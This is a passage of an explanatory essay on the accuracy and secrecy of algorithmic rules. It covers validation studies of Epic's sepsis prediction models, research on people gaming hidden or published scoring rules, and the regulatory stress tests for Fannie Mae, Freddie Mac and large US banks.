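Epic objected that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that flags many patients. But Michigan Medicine itself had adopted that threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested. The low threshold could explain many of the false alarms but not the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold could not have raised recall above 33%.

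Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, gave a better explanation for the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

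Whether an alert counts as early depends on whether it is timed against the formal criteria for sepsis or against the doctor's first action. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the score crosses the alert threshold at one o'clock, and the patient meets the formal criteria at three. The alert came two hours before the patient met the criteria but an hour after the doctor acted, so it gave the doctor no new information.

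Late alerts were a large part of the problem. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

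Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the definition of sepsis alone can affect the results. They ran Epic's second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and checked one set of scores against three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Precision was highest under the definition with the middle AUC, so which definition suits the model best depends on the measure used.

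An auditor and a vendor need to agree in advance on who counts as a case, when the case begins and whether scores after treatment count. Otherwise, the vendor can answer almost any bad result by pointing to another definition. Researchers tested Epic's separate model for children on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and it caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, with a precision of 3%. Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, that the researchers had measured the model against different criteria from its own. The objection may well be fair, but it's hard for a parent or a hospital board to judge after the fact.

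Epic also cited a 2025 study in which children with sepsis got fluids sooner after a hospital group adopted the paediatric model. That study appears to be *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which reports that children got fluids about 17 minutes sooner, even though the model's predictions were less accurate than the vendor's figures had suggested.

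### Alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, more than a year before the validation study came out, Michigan's university hospital paused the adult model's alerts because nurses reported that it had begun sending too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) retrospectively counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on an average day. Three weeks after those cases, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) did.

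Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which would by itself raise the percentage. But keeping healthier people out of hospital can't increase the number of alerts, which rose by 43%, so the patients still arriving must have been setting off more of them.

Anyone with the alert counts could see this drift without knowing the formula. The researchers didn't test whether the alerts had also become less accurate, and very sick patients may have warranted more of them. But even accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward, so Michigan had a reason to pause them without waiting to find out.

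### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The study's publication therefore didn't prompt the work, although the criticism may have shaped the result. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own records.

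The version released in 2022 is also harder to interpret. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that complex models of this kind might put "insurmountable barriers" in the way of local testing. So far, researchers have still been able to test the 2022 version repeatedly, as they did the first, by comparing its scores with outcomes.

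*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, covering 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each adjusted the model to their own patients. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
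|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those patients count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the others. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. That's a reasonable way to test the model, but a hospital that wants to know how many septic patients the model will catch should include these patients.

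The thresholds vary even more than the AUCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its analysed cases, perhaps far fewer. The site with the best AUC didn't have the best precision, because sepsis was rarer there and more of the patients could trigger false alarms.

Still, the second version of Epic's model is clearly better than the first. The researchers ran the first version in the background on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with precision between 7% and 14%. The second version beat it at every site and every threshold. In a video call, Epic told the researchers that the second version had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and those figures also held up reasonably well this time. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the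 second.

The two versions have nearly the same name, so readers can easily apply the results of one to the other. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered 22 validations of Epic's prediction tools. Only three of these, covering 11 sites, concerned the sepsis model, and all three tested the first version. The pooled AUC was 0.65, with an uncertainty range of 0.61 to 0.70. Results at individual sites ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review had mostly covered first-generation models. That is correct for sepsis, and press reports that use the 0.65 to judge the current model are mistaken.

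### One score per stay, or hundreds?

Most of the good results for the second version treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction. But a patient who stays four days gets 384 scores, and nurses have to deal with alerts as they come. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model both per stay and per prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction.

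Much of the gap comes from how the per-stay method picks its scores. For a septic patient, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms are not counted. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for septic patients, which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm.

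For the per-prediction figure, the researchers checked for each hour of each stay whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. Precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. When they also simulated the common hospital practice of muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after one fires, the AUC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms had muted later true alerts.

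Other researchers found a smaller drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 over eight hours. Both used locally trained versions, whereas the Boston hospitals ran the standard one. The Boston team also calculated results separately for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being most common soon after arrival. This may also explain some of the difference. A hospital choosing between these figures should probably ask which one matches how its staff will receive the alerts.

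### Why was the first version so poor?

Hospitals could measure the model's failure without reading its formula because they had every patient's scores and a record of whether and when sepsis developed. A patient or a journalist has neither, so they can't show that a rule they cannot inspect is failing. The hospitals' outcome labels could still miss cases, since common definitions of sepsis count only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a case, it doesn't appear among the model's misses.

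Showing that a model has decayed requires at least two measurements of its performance, made by the same standard at different times. Dutta and colleagues did this for the second version by calculating its AUC for each week of their nearly six-month study, and they found no drift. For the first version, the Michigan team could compare its own figure only with Epic's, which came from other hospitals, earlier years and a different definition of sepsis. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 might mean that medical practice had changed since 2015, that Michigan's patients were harder to predict, or that the model had never been good at giving early warning.

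Applying the Michigan definition to the records Epic used to build and check the model would have helped to separate these explanations. An AUC near 0.63 would have pointed to the definition, and one near 0.8 to the patients or the passage of time. Outsiders couldn't run this test without those records, even if they had the complete formula.

It is harder to say how much secrecy delayed the discovery. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes the Michigan team's observation that, three years after the model's release, nobody else had published an independent validation. Any hospital using the model could have tested it sooner, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them. But if Epic had published its accuracy document in 2018, outside experts could have questioned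 the billing codes and the timing of onset immediately, without patient data.

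## Does hiding a rule stop people from gaming it?

Patients don't try to fool a sepsis model, so hiding Epic's formula could not have been a defence against gaming. Tax evaders, benefit fraudsters and some borrowers do try to fool the systems that assess them. If they learn which facts a rule uses, they can change those facts without changing anything else.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect the main versions of the argument that secrecy prevents gaming. One of the strongest is about tax audits. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. If it published them, taxpayers whose returns looked nothing like the audited ones would learn that they could cheat at little risk. Some who had been honest might then start cheating, so publication could increase evasion as well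 as help people hide it.

Automation arguably makes gaming a greater danger. An interviewer who notices that every candidate now wears a suit can stop giving credit for suits, but a program gives the same output for the same input until someone changes it, even after many people learn the trick. One program may also replace thousands of officials. Credit bureaus and police forces make similar arguments. The Federal Reserve has raised a similar worry about its stress tests for banks, as has France's family benefits agency about its fraud score.

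### Which rules can people game?

Operators can rarely observe what they want to know, such as whether a borrower will repay, so they rely on proxies, which are observable facts that tend to correlate with it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the danger of disclosing a proxy depends on how closely it is tied to what it stands for, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to worse decisions.

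A rule is harder to game when the proxy it uses is closely tied to the crime. For example, a rule might flag airline passengers as possible drug smugglers if they pay cash for a ticket at the last minute. A smuggler who knew this could book two weeks ahead with a credit card. But smugglers may use cash because cards leave records, and may book late because of how their supply chains work. If so, evading the rule makes smuggling harder.

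People can change their behaviour to get a better decision without making the rule less accurate. A borrower who learns that late payments lower her credit score might start paying on time purely to raise it. She also becomes a better risk, so the lender loses nothing.

Disclosure seems harmless in mortgage lending. Since the 2008 financial crisis, Canadian banks have disclosed their measures of mortgage risk, including income, employment and liquid assets. Cofone and Strandburg report no gaming. They give no figures, but the reasoning is plausible. A bank can check an applicant's salary with the employer, and anyone tempted to lie about it already knew that income mattered.

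Publishing the locations of drink-driving checkpoints would defeat their purpose. A drunk driver who knows where the police are waiting can take a slightly longer route and be just as dangerous on it. The police could still publish how many drivers they stopped last year, and how many of them were drunk, without helping anyone avoid a checkpoint.

Disclosure has also done damage in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites a study from Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Keeping the weights secret would not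 have helped there, because the question itself suggested that a television might count against a household.

Cofone and Strandburg think false reporting is usually a minor threat, since operators can get their data from third parties. That may not hold for benefits, where claimants fill in many of the forms themselves. DWP withholds the inputs to its advances model, so outsiders can't tell whether the model relies on claimants' own answers or on records they can't change, and so can't test the claim that secrecy is necessary.

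In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), the same two lawyers argue that regulators and courts should treat such claims as open to rebuttal. An operator may sincerely fear gaming, or may want to hide how poor its proxies are.

Even a rule that people could game usually has parts they can't exploit. Suppose a parole board uses a model that predicts whether a prisoner will be rearrested, although the board cares about violent crime. Disclosing what the model predicts doesn't help a prisoner get a better score, but it lets the public ask whether rearrest is the right thing to predict. Disclosing the list of inputs is riskier, though people may struggle to exploit it without the weights, especially if the model combines many inputs in complicated ways.

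### A threshold that people can reach

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "strategic classification". Moritz Hardt and three co-authors set out the standard model in 2016. A person whose true data are x can change them to u, at a cost c(x, u), and chooses the u that maximises

f(u) − c(x, u)

where f(u) is the value of the decision that the rule f gives to someone with data u. People therefore change their data when the gain exceeds the cost. The designer moves first, knowing that they will do this, and looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded.

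Suppose a lender gives applicants whole-number scores, and those with a true score of 600 or more deserve a loan. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. Applicants can raise their scores through tricks that don't make them more likely to repay, such as opening more credit cards, at a cost of 0.05 per point. Nobody will add more than 20 points this way, because 20 points already cost as much as approval is worth (20 × 0.05 = 1).

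If the lender publishes a threshold of 600, everyone from 580 up can pass, so the lender wrongly accepts applicants who start between 580 and 599. (This assumes that an applicant at exactly 580, who only breaks even, goes ahead.) A lender who foresees this publishes a threshold of 620 instead. Every decision is then correct, because only applicants who start at 600 or above can afford to reach it. But a deserving applicant who starts at 605 must spend 0.75 on pointless tricks to get a loan she should have had anyway.

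Now suppose the lender keeps the threshold at 620 but hides it, and applicants believe it is 619. The applicant at 605 buys 14 points for 0.70 and fails by one point. Everyone else who starts between 600 and 618 also buys just enough points to reach 619 and fails, as does an applicant who starts at 619 and buys nothing. Because their guess was one point too low, every deserving applicant in this 20-point band misses out on the loan.

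| Lender's threshold | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 600, published | 600 | Accepts 580–599 |
| 600, hidden | 590 | None |
| 600, hidden | 610 | Accepts 590–599 |
| 620, published | 620 | None |
| 620, hidden | 619 | Rejects 600–619 |
| 620, hidden | 630 | Rejects 600–609 |

In this example, hiding the threshold of 600 never increases the lender's mistakes and often reduces them, but hiding the threshold of 620 never reduces them, because the lender raised it on the assumption that deserving applicants would know how much they had to raise their scores. The lender can't predict how many mistakes it will make in either case, since that depends on applicants' beliefs, which may vary.

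### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give this effect a name and a formula. If f is the real rule and f̂ is the rule people believe in, the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is the share when they respond to the published rule. A positive price means secrecy makes the designer's decisions worse. The price can be negative, as it is for the hidden threshold of 600 in the table.

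They prove that secrecy must raise the error rate if the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. All these people would pass under the published rule and fail under the secret one. Suppose the published rule gets 5% of cases wrong, and secrecy turns a pass into a fail for 12% of applicants. At most 5% of applicants were wrongly passed before, so at least 7% are now wrongly failed. Even if secrecy corrects every old mistake, the error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

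The condition most strongly favours publication when the designer already has an accurate rule that accounts for gaming, and many people are close enough to the threshold to cross it by gaming. It does not show that publication is better when the rule ignores gaming.

Ghalme and colleagues also ran the model on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. Each simulated applicant saw some other applicants' data and results, guessed the rule from them and changed details such as credit card use. When applicants saw few examples, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points. When each saw 4,096, far more than any real borrower is likely to see, the drop was still about four points.

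When applicants had few examples, roughly half of the deserving ones who would have passed a published rule failed the secret one. But the experiment used software to simulate the borrowers and took the platform's own risk scores as the "right" answers, so it can't show how often real people would make these mistakes.

### An experiment with real people

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

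Each week the app offered a challenge. In a typical one, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. A formula using at most three behaviours determined the payment. The standard formula for income rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. Some participants, chosen at random, saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn. The others saw only the target and the prize.

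The researchers compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind used whatever best predicted the target when people had no reason to change their behaviour. To build the robust kind, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, learned how hard each was to fake, and adjusted the formula for the faking they expected. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and sending messages was easier than getting other people to send them.

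They measured error as the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the formula paid people and what it should have paid, given their true characteristics. These are the results across all the targets:

| Formula | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Switching from the secret standard formula to the disclosed robust one raised error by 9%, give or take about 8 points. The robust design therefore avoided more than half of the increase in error from disclosure.

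Hiding the rule did not stop all gaming, but it clearly worked in the short run. Participants who couldn't see the formula were poor at guessing it. In 61% of the researchers' estimates, their behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the one that paid, though many of these shifts were small enough to be chance. Among participants who saw the formula, the figure was 26%.

This seems to conflict with the price of opacity, since even the robust formula did better when it was secret. The results probably differ because the Kenyan formula had no threshold to miss. Each extra call earned a little more, so a slightly wrong guess changed the payment only slightly. Unlike the lender's threshold of 620, the robust formula also didn't depend on honest people making an effort. Operators who make yes-or-no decisions should probably give more weight to Ghalme and colleagues' result, and those who set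 amounts to the Kenyan one.

There are other reasons not to apply the 23% elsewhere. The behaviours in the formulas explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and such loose proxies are the easiest kind to game. A lender with better proxies might lose less from disclosure. But people might work harder to fool a formula for a large loan than for $10.

The experiment also left little time for secrecy to fail. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received a secret challenge for the same target. This sensibly kept the two groups separate, but it means the results apply only to secret formulas that haven't yet leaked.

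### Who learns a secret rule first?

Hardt and his co-authors warned in 2016 that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who worked out a phone-based lender's rule this way. He studied its approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

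Repeat players have a large advantage. Someone who can submit applications with any score and see which ones pass can find a threshold between 1 and 1,000 in ten attempts by halving the range each time. An honest applicant usually makes one attempt, and if she fails, she learns only that the threshold is higher than her score. Insiders like the Colombian officials don't need to experiment.

How well people can guess a hidden rule also depends on their friends. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's real social network to simulate what members could learn from the results of their friends and their friends' friends. One well-connected member knew people who had been accepted and people who had been rejected, guessed correctly that she would pass, and left her details unchanged. Another member would also have passed with her true details, but all except one of the people she could learn from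 had been rejected, so she changed her details unnecessarily and lost the loan.

Ordinary people can sometimes learn more about a hidden rule by pooling what they know. In Germany, volunteers in a project called OpenSCHUFA collected people's credit data to try to reconstruct the secret formula behind the country's best-known credit score. Few benefit claimants have a similar project to help them.

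Publishing the rule wouldn't make everyone equal, because some people are better at changing their behaviour even when they know what the rule rewards. In Kenya, the researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th. But secrecy adds an inequality in knowledge, which favours people who apply often or know an insider. Organised fraudsters are more likely to have these advantages than someone applying for a single advance.

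### What are delay and uncertainty worth?

Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that it reduces gaming even if rules leak. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed months of work, and most people wouldn't bother. Uncertainty also makes gaming less attractive to those who try. In the lending example, an applicant who knows the threshold will buy up to 20 points. One who thinks her plan has a 40% chance of working will buy at most eight, because 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8. If she dislikes risk, she will buy fewer.

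A designer may be able to get some of this benefit without hiding everything. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a designer who leaves people unsure which of several possible rules is in force. In a simulation, a fully disclosed rule that accounted for gaming was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. Using three rules also required little effort from honest people. In this study the designer plans the uncertainty, whereas Ghalme and colleagues' lender doesn't know what its applicants believe. A rule could separate the two groups in the simulated data perfectly, so gains in real use would probably be smaller.

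Delaying a leak is useful only if the operator replaces the rule before the leak does much harm. Many operators combine secrecy with regular retraining for this reason, but retraining needs outcome labels, which can take months to arrive. If fraudsters need three months to work out a rule and the operator needs four to learn which claims were fraudulent, the fraudsters will work out each new rule before the operator has the labels to replace it.

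Retraining can also fail to produce a stable formula. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a standard formula that people gamed and the operator then refitted to the gamed data, repeatedly. The formula alternated between heavy and light use of the behaviour that was easiest to fake. In the rounds they report, its squared error was below 2 on the data used to fit it and above 1,000 once people had responded. A robust formula had an error of about 7 in both cases. The researchers chose conditions in which gaming does a lot of damage. When they simulated retraining with the Kenyan data, the retrained formula came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse, only slightly for income but more for intelligence.

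An operator with a secret rule also may not know when the secret gets out. A lender that publishes its threshold can expect gaming from the first day and design for it. A lender that hides a threshold of 600 may be right for years to assume that nobody is gaming it, until applicants with true scores of 585 begin to arrive with scores of 600. The lender might notice a cluster of scores just above the threshold, but a careful fraudster would avoid that cluster by aiming a little higher.

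The lender will eventually see the extra defaults because it made those loans, but a fraud agency may see nothing, because people who learn to stay below its threshold are no longer investigated. As in the earlier fraud example, the agency would then not notice its recall falling unless it also checked unflagged claims at random.

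## Can a published rule fail unnoticed too?

A published rule may stop working without its readers noticing. From 2002 to 2008, an American regulator used a fully published model to check whether two large mortgage firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, could survive a housing slump. On their reported figures, both firms passed every quarter up to the summer before the government had to rescue them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a similar kind of model for large banks but kept the full equations secret until October 2025.

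Both models are stress tests, which estimate how much a firm would lose in an imaginary crisis. The Federal Reserve's latest test tested 32 banks against a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm absorbs such losses with its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and that it doesn't have to pay back. The regulator uses the test to decide how much capital each firm must hold, and that amount is the decision boundary. If the model underestimates losses, a firm can pass with too little capital.

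The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how a bank's result becomes a requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest capital ratio in the test + one year's planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank's capital starts at 13% and falls to 9.5% in the imaginary recession, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. It must then hold a buffer of 4% on top of the ordinary minimum. If the model understates the fall by one percentage point, the buffer is only 3%, and a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can hold $10 billion less capital than it should.

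### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and directed it to set their minimum capital using a stress test, which took almost a decade to write. Three Federal Reserve economists, Frame, Gerardi and Willen, wrote the main study of what went wrong with the test, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*.

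OFHEO began with a formula for the chance that a borrower would default or repay early. Its inputs included the age of the loan, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth. Each quarter OFHEO simulated how the firms' current loans would perform over ten years. In the simulations, house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbours from 1984 to 1993, and interest rates rose sharply in one version and fell sharply in another. A firm needed enough capital to stay solvent for all ten years, plus 30% to cover management and operational risks.

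The law required OFHEO to make the test public and specific enough for anyone with the right data to apply it. OFHEO therefore printed every equation, weight and scenario in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. When the test took effect, three prominent economists concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that a firm meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

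Both firms reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it applied. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and on the corrected figures it only just met the requirement in 2003. In the first quarter of 2008, with house prices already well down, both firms still had much more capital than the test required. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

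OFHEO had fitted the formula to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997, and it never refitted it while the test was in force. Frame and colleagues used the published weights to calculate the formula's predictions for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the firms' most common type of loan. They used actual house prices and interest rates, so errors in forecasting the economy could not affect the results. At the end of 2007 the formula predicted that about 0.5% of these loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008, which made defaults four to five times the forecast.

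This was largely concept drift, because loans with the same recorded facts had become more likely to default. The change is easy to see in the published weights, which were 0.233 for a loan of more than 90% of the home's value and −1.150 for a loan of 60% or less. All else equal, that makes the larger loan about four times as likely to default, since e^(0.233 + 1.150) ≈ 4. When the researchers refitted the formula to data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16.

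### How much earlier could the warning have come?

To test whether maintaining the formula better would have helped, the researchers refitted it every quarter to the latest seven years of data. They then added information that OFHEO had left out, including credit scores, whether borrowers had documented their income, local unemployment and county-level house prices. Unemployment and county prices improved the forecasts most. Finally, they replaced OFHEO's hypothetical path for house prices with the actual path after 2006.

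For each version, they worked out when expected losses on these mortgages would have passed 0.45% of the amount lent. The law already required at least that much capital for loan guarantees, so the stress test could raise the requirement only above that level.

| Formula | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
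| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Refitted, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

Refitting the formula alone would have brought the warning forward by three quarters and made it much stronger. By the time of the rescue, the original formula put expected losses at 0.51%, the refitted one at 1.7%, and the one with added variables at 3.7%.

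The last column needs more caution, because nobody in 2006 knew how far house prices would fall. OFHEO had assumed a drop of 11% from peak to trough, and the actual drop was almost 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for underestimating a crash that most of the market also underestimated. They do criticise it for assuming that prices would rise slightly for the first ten quarters of the imaginary crisis, even though borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

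Even the most accurate version would have passed both firms until 2006. Taken literally, the results mean that the firms could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible. The test deliberately covered only loans the firms already had, because the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had advised in 2002 against guessing what loans they would make in future. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

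An earlier warning might not have saved the firms either. OFHEO would have had to make them raise a lot of capital quickly, charge more for guarantees or shrink, and any of these would have made mortgages harder to get just as the market was turning.

### What could outsiders see?

Anyone could have read in 2006 that the formula came from loans made before 1998 and that house prices rose at the start of the test's imaginary crisis. Some outsiders did study the test. Before the rescue, a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged OFHEO to measure the firms' interest-rate risk more accurately. The test may have measured that risk poorly, but most of the losses from 2008 to 2010 came from defaults on mortgages that the firms had guaranteed.

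Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not release records of individual loans at the time, so outsiders who read the formula couldn't easily check it against the firms' own defaults. The Michigan hospital in the sepsis case was in a better position to notice a failure because it had the patients' outcomes, even though the researchers treated the formula as a black box.

Frame and colleagues got around the problem by using a commercial database that covered a large share of US mortgages and identified which loans belonged to each firm. They checked that its average loan sizes and interest rates resembled the regulator's figures. When they fitted OFHEO's formula to the late-1990s data, they got weights similar to the published ones. If OFHEO had kept the formula secret, the researchers could have shown that defaults rose, but not that stale weights were one reason the test missed the rise.

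Their first results appeared in a 2013 draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, almost five years after the rescue. A well-funded outsider might have done similar work sooner. OFHEO had both the formula and the firms' own loan records, so it could have compared forecasts with defaults in any quarter.

### Did disclosure freeze the formula?

Frame and colleagues suggest that disclosure may explain why OFHEO never updated the formula. Every weight was part of a regulation, so changing any weight meant proposing a new rule, inviting comments and answering them. OFHEO had needed two rounds of proposals, in 1996 and 1999, to adopt the first version. The firms also wanted to be able to calculate their own requirements in advance. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box".

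They call this one potential reason, but they can't test it with their data. OFHEO published technical amendments to the rule in December 2006, so the procedure didn't prevent every change.

Politics is at least as good an explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and after it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a draft of its 2005 budget would have withheld money until its director was replaced. A regulator in that position had good reason not to raise the two firms' capital requirements. A secret formula might have been easier to change quietly, but the firms would still have noticed a higher requirement and complained.

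Frame and colleagues consider the disclosure law's duty to publish fairly harmless. They worry more about how OFHEO interpreted the duty to make the test reproducible, which it met by writing fixed numbers into the regulation. OFHEO could perhaps have written in a procedure instead, such as refitting the formula each quarter to the latest seven years of loans. Anyone with the data could still have reproduced the result, and the weights would have kept up with the market. It is unclear whether the 1992 law would have allowed this.

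The researchers raise a second possible drawback of publication. Because the firms knew exactly what the test measured, they had less reason to build their own systems for measuring risk, and they could take on risks that it measured badly. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much this happened.

### Why did the Federal Reserve keep its models secret?

The US government first used stress tests on banks in 2009, to restore confidence in 19 of the largest. After the financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to run them every year, and since 2020 the Fed has used the results directly in setting the stress capital buffer. The Fed published the scenarios every February and the results every June. But it withheld many of the equations and variables it used to calculate the results from the scenarios (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress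 test coming soon*).

The main argument for secrecy was that a bank that knew the models could "game the result", as Volkova puts it in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to run its bank supervision, explains in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that a bank could move money into assets whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose the model projects a 4% loss in a recession on each of two kinds of loan, but the bank's own analysts expect 4% on one and 7% on the other. If the second kind pays more interest, the bank can earn more by moving $10 billion into it from the first. It would not need any more capital, although its likely loss in a recession would rise from $400 million to $700 million.

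A bank could also make its balance sheet look safer just before the test, or buy short-lived protection against the particular losses in the scenario. Barr also worried about a "model monoculture". If every bank plans around the Fed's model, banks may put less effort into their own models and crowd into the same assets. An error in the Fed's model could then hurt all of them.

Banks had complained for years that the secret models made their requirements unpredictable. On 23 December 2024, the Fed promised to open the models to public comment. Banks and business groups sued the next day, according to a press release cited in a Senate Banking Committee document. Hintze (2026) writes that they objected to the opaque models because they led to volatile and sometimes unjust results.

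The Fed published its proposal on 24 October 2025 with full documentation of the models. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, the documentation contains equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them. The Fed's board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against.

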